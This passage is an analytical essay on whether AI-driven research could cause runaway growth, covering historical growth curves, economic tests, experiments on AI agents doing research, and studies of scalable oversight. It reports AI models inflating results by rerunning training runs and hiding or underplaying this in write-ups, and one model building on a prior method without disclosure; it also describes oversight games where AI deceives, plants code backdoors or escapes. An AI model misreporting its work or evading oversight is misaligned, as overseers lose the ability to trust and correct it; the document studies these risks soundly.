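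Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts, and the uncertainty about returns justifies that caution. One published estimate gives the returns ratio a 90 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 2.1. Using a plausible probability distribution over that range, they find about a one in four chance that the ratio is too low for any singularity. If it is high enough, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years.

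They also confirm Ord's main conclusion with a different equation. If each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the automated researchers, there is no singularity, however short the delay. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of ability doubles about every 6.4 months. Ability then grows faster than the steady exponential in Solomonoff's example with a minimum, because the gain from each round keeps growing.

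### Neither intelligence nor understanding

Most of these models measure efficiency and others leave *A* undefined, but none measures intelligence. The choice of quantity matters because some quantities can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between mistakes. As its reliability rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent and on to 100 per cent, that time becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. He thinks the time horizon published by METR, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, has the same property. An infinite score would mean perfect performance on the sort of computer work in the test, but the system might still be slow to learn or short of original ideas.

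The models include even less about people. Li and colleagues come closest, with an extension in which part of the automated workforce works on oversight. Oversight has its own research equation, with separate returns and growing difficulty. If a fixed share of the workforce goes to oversight, whether oversight keeps pace in the long run usually depends on the exponents, not the size of the share. They also construct a case in which so much labour moves to oversight that the singularity disappears and ability grows only exponentially, yet oversight still falls further behind. Nobody has estimated the exponents for oversight, and the extension leaves out the people who would have to read and act on the automated overseers' findings.

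Solomonoff considered the people who would have to keep up, though he left them out of his equations. He imagined a scientific community a hundred times as large as the one he knew, and compared the result to receiving relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, lasers, nuclear weapons and computers all in one year, when any one of them might take a person years to understand. He hoped that the machines would explain their inventions, and thought people would be foolish to use any that nobody could understand. His hundredfold increase is far from infinite, as is the tenfold increase in Ord's example, where AI research would make a decade of progress every year without a singularity or any change in the shape of the curve. Whether people could follow progress at that pace depends on how quickly they can learn, check and decide, which these equations don't include.

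## The long-run record of population, output and invention

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity in November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The failure is still relevant because the curve worked well for decades and its mechanism is close to the one that forecasters now propose for AI.

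### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, began with the way biologists model animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then their numbers level off. He and his two co-authors suspected that people were different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope with nature better than a smaller one. They therefore let the growth rate in their model rise with population instead of falling.

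They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is very nearly the curve Walsh used to illustrate a mathematical singularity. It differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the singularity, so in 1960 the doubling time was about 33 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

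The exact day, Friday the 13th, was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve was a serious attempt to describe the data. The table compares it with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

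| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the population's departure from the formula to about 1993. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. Population grew faster than the formula required during that decade, which hid the later slowdown for a generation. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 per cent a year, but actual growth was about 1.7 per cent. The growth rate is therefore a better sign of a singularity than the level, which can stay close to the curve for thirty years after the mechanism behind it has stopped working.

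The mechanism stopped because people had fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for that choice, which is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper. On its last page, von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals for legislation and heavy taxes on large families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments did use coercion, most notoriously China's, but in most countries couples chose to have smaller families.

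*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek from the start. Rocha discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster and understood it to mean that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves. The doomsday paper's tone supports this reading. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the curve backwards, for fun, and found that it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

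### A million years of population

The economist Michael Kremer gave this kind of growth a better foundation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two assumptions. The first is that a larger population produces more ideas, which, unlike an ox or a field, any number of people can use at once. The second is that for most of history the available technology limited how many people could stay alive. Together they imply that a population's percentage growth rate should be proportional to its size.

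Kremer tested this on a population series that starts in one million BC. The growth rates below follow from the economist Brad DeLong's summary of the series, published by Equitable Growth.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
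| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% |

Growth clearly sped up over the whole period, but not smoothly. It fell by about two-thirds in the first millennium AD. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) tabulates the more detailed version of the series, in which world population was 190 million in both 200 and 400. The early figures are little better than informed guesses. Kremer's series has 170 million people in the year 1, while the doomsday formula gives only about 95 million.

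Kremer's other test depends less on such guesses. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster in the ten thousand years or so before European ships arrived. In 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the prediction, but five cases are very few, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate.

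The record supports the idea that more minds bring faster progress. It is weaker evidence that the acceleration must continue, because the rough proportionality Kremer found between population and its growth rate ended around 1950.

### Continuous acceleration or a few jumps

The same history can also be described without a curve that heads for infinity. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used estimates of world output instead of population and divided them into three eras (hunting, farming and industry), each with a steady doubling time. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial economy.

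If growth accelerates continuously, the fairly steady growth of the past century is a break with the trend. In Hanson's account, steady growth is normal in the middle of an era, and another jump should follow. He found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, which is about eight doublings. At the industrial era's growth rate, that takes some 120 years, so a new era would be roughly due.

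Hanson concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, with a doubling time of days. The evidence is weak because there have been only two jumps, one of about 280-fold and one of 60-fold. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those ratios gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson (1998) gave a wider range, from one month to four years, in an email list post titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*. A four-year doubling time means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be startling, but governments could probably follow it. With a one-month doubling time, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

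The data are too poor to settle which description is right. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says it is undisputed that the industrial era is far shorter and faster than the two before it, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new kind of growth explains this. The economist David Roodman, who extended Kremer's and Hanson's work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. The present slowdown might end the same way, though he says it is impossible to be sure.

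### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil claims that the acceleration is much older than the economy. According to his law of accelerating returns, every kind of evolution builds on its earlier products, as technology does. For example, cells made animals possible, and language made writing possible. He therefore predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

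Kurzweil's best-known evidence, in *The Singularity Is Near*, is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

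One problem with the chart is its choice of events, which the biologist PZ Myers attacked. It includes the appearance of mammals, primates, apes, the human family and the genus *Homo*, each a smaller branch of the one before and each including humans. A list drawn up to trace the history of beetles would have different events, with different gaps between them.

The axes are a worse problem. Suppose a historian lists one event from a year ago, one from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and so on, because she knows less about earlier ages. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the points lie on a straight line even if the world never sped up. Because the chart measures ages from the present, it always puts the singularity near the present. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, noticed that if you end the chart in an earlier year and measure ages from there, you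 get much the same line, and the singularity again seems to be just ahead.

Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists of milestones from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The milestones scatter around the same line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself well, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the axes. All the compilers lived in modern times and knew far more about the last thousand years than about any thousand years in the Stone Age, so they share the bias that produces the line.

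The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled the lists, didn't accept the conclusion Kurzweil drew from them either. Growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Modis found that an S-curve also fitted the milestones, which would mean the pace of change was close to its peak.

An S-curve is very hard to recognise early. Take a quantity that starts at 1, doubles every year at first and can never exceed 1,000. After five years it has reached 31, while exponential growth would have reached 32. After ten years the figures are about 506 and 1,024. Measurements from the first five years would not reliably have shown the ceiling.

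Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one reaches its limit another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the whole series stays exponential. His figures for the amount of computing that a dollar buys support this over more than a century, and they are much better evidence than the milestones because they are measurements. But they describe a series in which the next technology always arrived, and some lines of progress stop. The economist John Quiggin reposted an old review of Kurzweil's book in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012). In a comment there, the computer scientist John Mashey pointed out that Intel's chips had reached a clock speed of about 3 gigahertz in 2002 and were still at about 3 in 2012, when doubling every two years would have brought them to nearly 100. Makers put several processors on each chip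 instead, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up.

### More researchers for the same growth

If the law of accelerating returns held generally, researchers with better tools should be getting more done. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the reverse in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate in a field by its effective number of researchers. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had drifted down, so each researcher's contribution to growth had fallen by a factor of 41. They found that research productivity had also fallen for crop yields, medicine and Moore's law, which Thorstad cites.

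At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. This fits badly with the simplest version of Kremer's theory, in which a given number of people adds the same amount to the growth rate however much they already know. Bloom and his co-authors find that this amount halves every 13 years. Probably ideas were always getting harder to find and figures that cover whole centuries are too coarse to show it, though the trend may have begun only in the twentieth century.

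Robert Gordon is similarly pessimistic about output. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine could each arrive only once. He measured total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't account for. It grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, then by 0.6 per cent a year until 1994. Growth rose to 1.0 per cent in the next decade, during the internet boom, and fell to 0.4 per cent from 2004 to 2014.

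Official statistics largely miss free services such as online maps, so Gordon's figures for the final years may be somewhat too low, but they would have to be far too low to hide an acceleration. His evidence therefore refutes the claim that technology in general was speeding up in those years. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because he was arguing from inventions people had already made.

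### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked what an economy approaching a singularity would look like. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. He reasoned that cheap computing can raise the growth of the whole economy only if it readily replaces other things. Otherwise people get computing almost free and keep spending their money on houses and haircuts. His main tests were as follows.

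| What Nordhaus examined | What an approaching singularity requires | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending | A shift towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No general shift |
| Productivity growth | Acceleration | None |
| Wage growth | Acceleration | None |
| Capital compared with output | A rising ratio | No clear rise |
| Capital's share of income | An increase | A slow increase |
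| Computing and software's share of capital | An increase | A slow increase |

Even the two favourable trends were so slow that the singularity would still be about a century away if they continued. Nordhaus also saw no systematic rise in unemployment, according to *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon*, an article reposted by C C (2018).

Anyone can repeat these tests, which is their main strength. But the data predate current AI systems, and even with newer data the tests would give a late warning. If an AI company's models were rapidly improving their own successors, little of this would appear in national accounts until the company sold the results, so a test that finds no rapid change in the economy can't rule out rapid change inside a laboratory.

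### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin raised the same question with a simpler argument in his 2005 review of Kurzweil, ten years before Nordhaus. He republished the review on 19 October 2026 with a new introduction. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away, but this comparison is weaker than the 2005 argument.

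It concerns the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computing people buy when the price falls. Suppose the price halves. If people buy twice as much, they spend the same as before and the elasticity is 1. If they buy three times as much, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and eventually the economy grows as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent once the industry went digital. If people buy only 50 per cent more, computing's share shrinks towards nothing, and progress in computing eventually hardly affects growth.

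On this account, growth can continue at around 3 per cent only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. Economists call such a balance a knife-edge and normally distrust it. Quiggin suggested that the balance might last if most problems eventually resemble weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples of weak returns to computing power.

The first results supported the sceptics. The economist JW Mason replied to the 2012 repost with American figures for the previous decade. Adjusted for quality, the country's stock of computers had more than doubled, but its value at current prices had risen only 3 per cent because computers had become much cheaper. The value of all business equipment and software had risen 39 per cent, so computers made up a smaller share of it.

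*The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin's (2026) follow-up of 29 November, applies the question to AI, where the price of a token is falling and use is rising fast. He writes that AI could grow until it takes over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, or it could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. In the second case, investors will lose most of what they have put into data centres. He finds this outcome a bit more plausible at present and cites a chart on which spending on tokens has flattened, but says "no one can tell for sure".

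A few months of flat spending are too little evidence to decide this. Flat spending implies an elasticity of 1, and Quiggin himself says that a small change in either direction would produce a quite different outcome. Neither outcome would settle whether people can keep control, because coding and mathematics, his two examples of fields that AI might transform while the rest of the economy carries on, are also the two skills that AI research needs most.

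### What changes if machines do the research

All these trends come from a world in which people did the research, so they are useful only within limits. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes the older pattern as a loop in which more people had more ideas, and more ideas fed more people. The loop broke around 1960, when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. Companies kept hiring researchers, but from a population that was growing ever more slowly. AI could close the loop again by letting companies turn money directly into researchers.

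Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* finds that standard economic models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for labour, because output then pays for more machines, which produce more output. Without that assumption, the same models can produce the steady growth of the past century. The decisive question is whether AI can do the work of researchers. Population figures from the Bronze Age provide no evidence on this, and neither does a century of steady growth, because no machine in that time could have replaced a researcher.

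We can learn about the rest of the loop from history. Growth has accelerated many times over, so a forecaster who treats 3 per cent a year as fixed is ignoring most of the record. Research also gets harder over time, and a workforce of machines would have to grow fast enough to make up for that. Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software just as the first date predicted for it to reach infinity is passing.

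The first forecast failed because it took family size as fixed. Long before food or land ran out, millions of couples decided to have fewer children. Nobody had to coordinate them, because smaller families suited them. The corresponding decision for AI is how many automated researchers to run and how quickly to replace them with better ones. The companies that make this decision have strong reasons to run more researchers and replace them faster.

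## Controlled tests of AI researchers and of human judges

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do the research behind better AI. People's ability to stay in control of one depends partly on whether they can judge work they could not have done themselves. Experiments have tested both abilities on a small scale, mostly with short tasks and with models that were soon replaced.

### Inventing a training method

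In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours on the processors that train AI models, had no internet access, and was told to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

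Epoch scored each new method by how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method it matched. For example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have matched 15 per cent of the improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent when the methods were compared after similar running times. Its figure was 35 per cent on a generous reading that does not adjust for how much its method slowed training. Even the small gain of 15 per cent seems to have come from copying older methods that the model already knew. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, gives Fable 5 a score of 2 per cent, which is practically no gain.

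Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs when they stopped making progress. Scores vary at random from run to run, so keeping the best score from enough runs will make even a useless method look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye do not know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, people had to check every result, and a laboratory that must do so saves much less labour than it appears to.

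Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when the testers gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as thinking of one.

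The test has only one target, a method that had already succeeded when Epoch chose it. No human team attempted the same task under the same conditions. Good researchers with 3,000 processor-hours might also fail to invent a method as good, so a score of 15 per cent does not mean that the model is 15 per cent as good as a researcher. The test also becomes unreliable once the paper is in the training data, and Epoch then has to find another paper.

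### Questions from unpublished papers

Much research has no score to improve, so the researcher has to decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two good unpublished papers. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

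One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, labelled TabPFN after a model that makes predictions from tables of data, was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and open access to the web. The original authors rejected both papers.

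| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

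The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it never changed course again and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half their budget for the model.

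Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. A researcher might have started again, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until their papers were thorough but covered very little.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, in case their set-up had caused the earlier failure. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. Its experiments were also too small, and it too produced nothing new.

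It did report its negative result honestly, as the other agents had. In Epoch's test, however, the same model had inflated its results. This may be because Epoch's task had a score the model could raise by luck, while a conference paper has to convince a referee. If so, whether a model reports its work honestly depends on the task, and good conduct in one kind of research is weak evidence of good conduct in another.

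Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they might have favoured their own approach. Some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The team discloses this and has released the expert reviews so that others can check its interpretation. It has withheld the detailed logs for the TabPFN question because the original paper on it was not yet public. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test.

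Kirgis and colleagues defend giving the agents six days, although the original authors had worked on their questions for months. They point out that the agents finished with time and money to spare, and that the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. This is convincing for these agents, but a model that could use a month well might do much better with one.

Other experimenters have sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, where the reviewers do not know who wrote them. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Such results are hard to interpret, partly because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed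 again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which agents also chose the research question. AI reviewers judged the five resulting papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the agents' own reviews, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

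### Research with a score to improve

Agents do far better when they have a score that measures whether each change has helped. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts to train a small language model faster, using 18 models and lasting up to eight days each. Some beat the human baseline, according to Kirgis and colleagues. *A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, describes an Amazon system that spent several weeks improving a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, without human direction. The system came eighth out of roughly 4,000 in a public competition, scoring 0.86 against the best human entry's 0.87.

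These results are impressive, but people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that methods from its contest would work at scale or that developers would use them to train real models.

How much this matters for an intelligence explosion depends on where progress in AI comes from. If most of it comes from thousands of small gains on known measures, agents could speed it up greatly even if no conference would accept their papers. If progress depends on someone choosing the right problem, or noticing that a whole approach is wrong, human judgement remains the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended in this way. Until this is known, their result is evidence against full automation by mid-2026 models, but much weaker evidence against a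 large speed-up.

In June, METR (2026) similarly concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR did not consider its own measurement of the model robust, so it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

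Still, some of the evidence for these limits is already out of date. To support their claim that agents do not adapt well, Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment with a complex board game. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could keep notes on what they had learned, but had not improved after 30 games. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 improve substantially within ten games. A board game is not a research project, but an agent built on the models Ou tested may not fail in the same way.

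### Trials with skilled programmers

AI could also speed up research by helping people who still do most of it themselves. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. If the programmers had chosen, they might have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made the tools look better than they were.

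The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. The programmers also knew their code extremely well, so AI had less to contribute than it would have on an unfamiliar project.

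The slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date. People may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, however, since those who had just done the work thought it had sped them up and were wrong by nearly 40 percentage points. Staff surveys are therefore poor evidence of how much AI speeds up a laboratory. Companies' figures for the share of their code that AI writes are also poor evidence, because they do not measure time.

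METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how AI now affects productivity. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), programmers had come to rely on AI so much that they were unwilling to work without it, which a control group has to do. The same article warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent gain.

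Such refusals can hide a real benefit, so the gains from AI become harder to measure as people come to depend on it. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25 per cent. If she refuses to risk doing the first kind without AI and leaves them out of the trial, the remaining tasks will show no saving. But her refusal does not prove that AI saves her time, since the programmers in the first trial believed in a saving that did not exist.

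### Debate between machines

Kirgis and colleagues could rely on judges who had already answered the same questions. People who oversee a system more capable than themselves will not have that advantage. To imitate this situation, experimenters use a question whose answer they know and either withhold information from the judge or choose a weak judge. They then test whether some procedure helps the judge find the right answer.

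Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such procedure, debate, in 2018. In the version that Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used, it works like this:

1. Two AI models receive the same question and must defend opposing answers.
2. They argue for three rounds, and each can read everything the other has said.
3. A weaker judge reads the transcript and picks a winner.

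The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. The judge only has to recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.

Irving and his co-authors demonstrated the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a simple program that was given only a few pixels of each picture, and it identified the digit much more accurately when two debaters chose the pixels than when they were chosen at random. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Both human judges and weaker AI models answered more accurately with a debate than without one.

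The judges in the story experiments lacked information rather than ability, since anyone who can read can follow a passage once somebody quotes it. But a judge may be unable to understand a flaw in a new theory of physics even after the best possible explanation, and the story experiments provide little evidence about that case. Engels and colleagues add that capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

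### Weak teachers and strong students

Weak-to-strong supervision approaches the problem through training. People teach AI models by telling them which answers are good, and some of those judgements will be wrong if the model knows more than its teachers. The danger is that the model learns to repeat their mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI set up a small version of the problem, with a weak AI model in place of the human teachers:

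1. Train the weak model on correct answers, so that it becomes a fairly good teacher.
2. Let it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
3. Train a stronger model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the stronger model on correct answers, to find out what it can do at its best.

The measure of success is how much of the gap between the teacher and the best possible student closes:

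share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student it trains 72 per cent, and the same student trained on correct answers 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the highest score, or 60 per cent of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60 per cent and so recover none of the gap.

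Burns and colleagues used a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, to teach GPT-4. When they used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers over the teacher's, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on ordinary language tasks. This was much better than its teacher but still short of its own best. The method worked less well on other tasks, including the one closest to how developers train chatbots.

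In 2026 Anthropic set AI agents to work on improving a technique in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements about chat replies, mathematics and computer code. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did better than humans, though the human comparison was limited. So AI can already do some useful safety research, at least when the results can be scored.

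But experimenters can measure how much of the gap a student has recovered only because they have the correct answers. They would have none in the case that matters most, training a superintelligence to do something no person could check. GPT-4 had also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about the kinds of questions in the test, so the teacher may only have had to draw out abilities the student already had. For a discovery that no person had made, the student might not have such abilities.

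### How oversight fails as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues studied how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls further behind the AI it oversees. They had AI models play four games against one another, with one side trying to deceive or escape and the other trying to prevent it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and plotted these ratings against its general ability, measured by its rating on a website where users vote for the better of two replies.

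They used the fitted lines to calculate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability. With a gap that size, users would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from extra ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
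| Debate | Pick the true answer of two | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | System |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge guessing at random is right half the time. At this gap, debate barely helps the judge do better than chance. The success rates fall further when the gap is wider.

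The last column is more encouraging. In three of the games, performance improved faster with capability for overseers than for deceivers, so oversight might keep up if overseers also become more capable. The exception, Backdoor Code, is less worrying than it looks. More capable models did better at it because more of their hidden faults worked as intended, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those from less capable models.

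The figures in the table already assume the best available strategy, which may be to use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each step, but every check must succeed, so it also adds chances to fail. In one example from Engels and colleagues, an overseer would catch a system of equal ability 76 per cent of the time, but one 500 points stronger only 15 per cent of the time. If the gap were split into two steps of 250 points, oversight would succeed 43 per cent of the time at each step, and therefore 18 per cent overall. Using three steps would lower the overall rate to 16 per cent.

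Chains work much better when the overseer has a large advantage over a system of equal ability. In some cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, a chain raises the chance of success from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. When the system has the advantage instead, a single step works best, but the chance of success is still poor. Developers who want to rely on a chain should therefore look first for tasks in which checking is much easier than deceiving.

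Engels and colleagues also show how risk builds up when developers have to oversee one new system after another. If each round has a probability *p* of failing for good, and a round comes every τ months, the chance that people still have control after *t* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

If each round carries a 1 per cent risk of losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 rounds, which take 69 months at one round a month or 69 weeks at one round a week. More frequent rounds therefore make the same quality of oversight less safe, even before counting the time they take away from reviewers. The formula uses the same risk for every round, but developers might learn from each one, or the systems might become harder to oversee.

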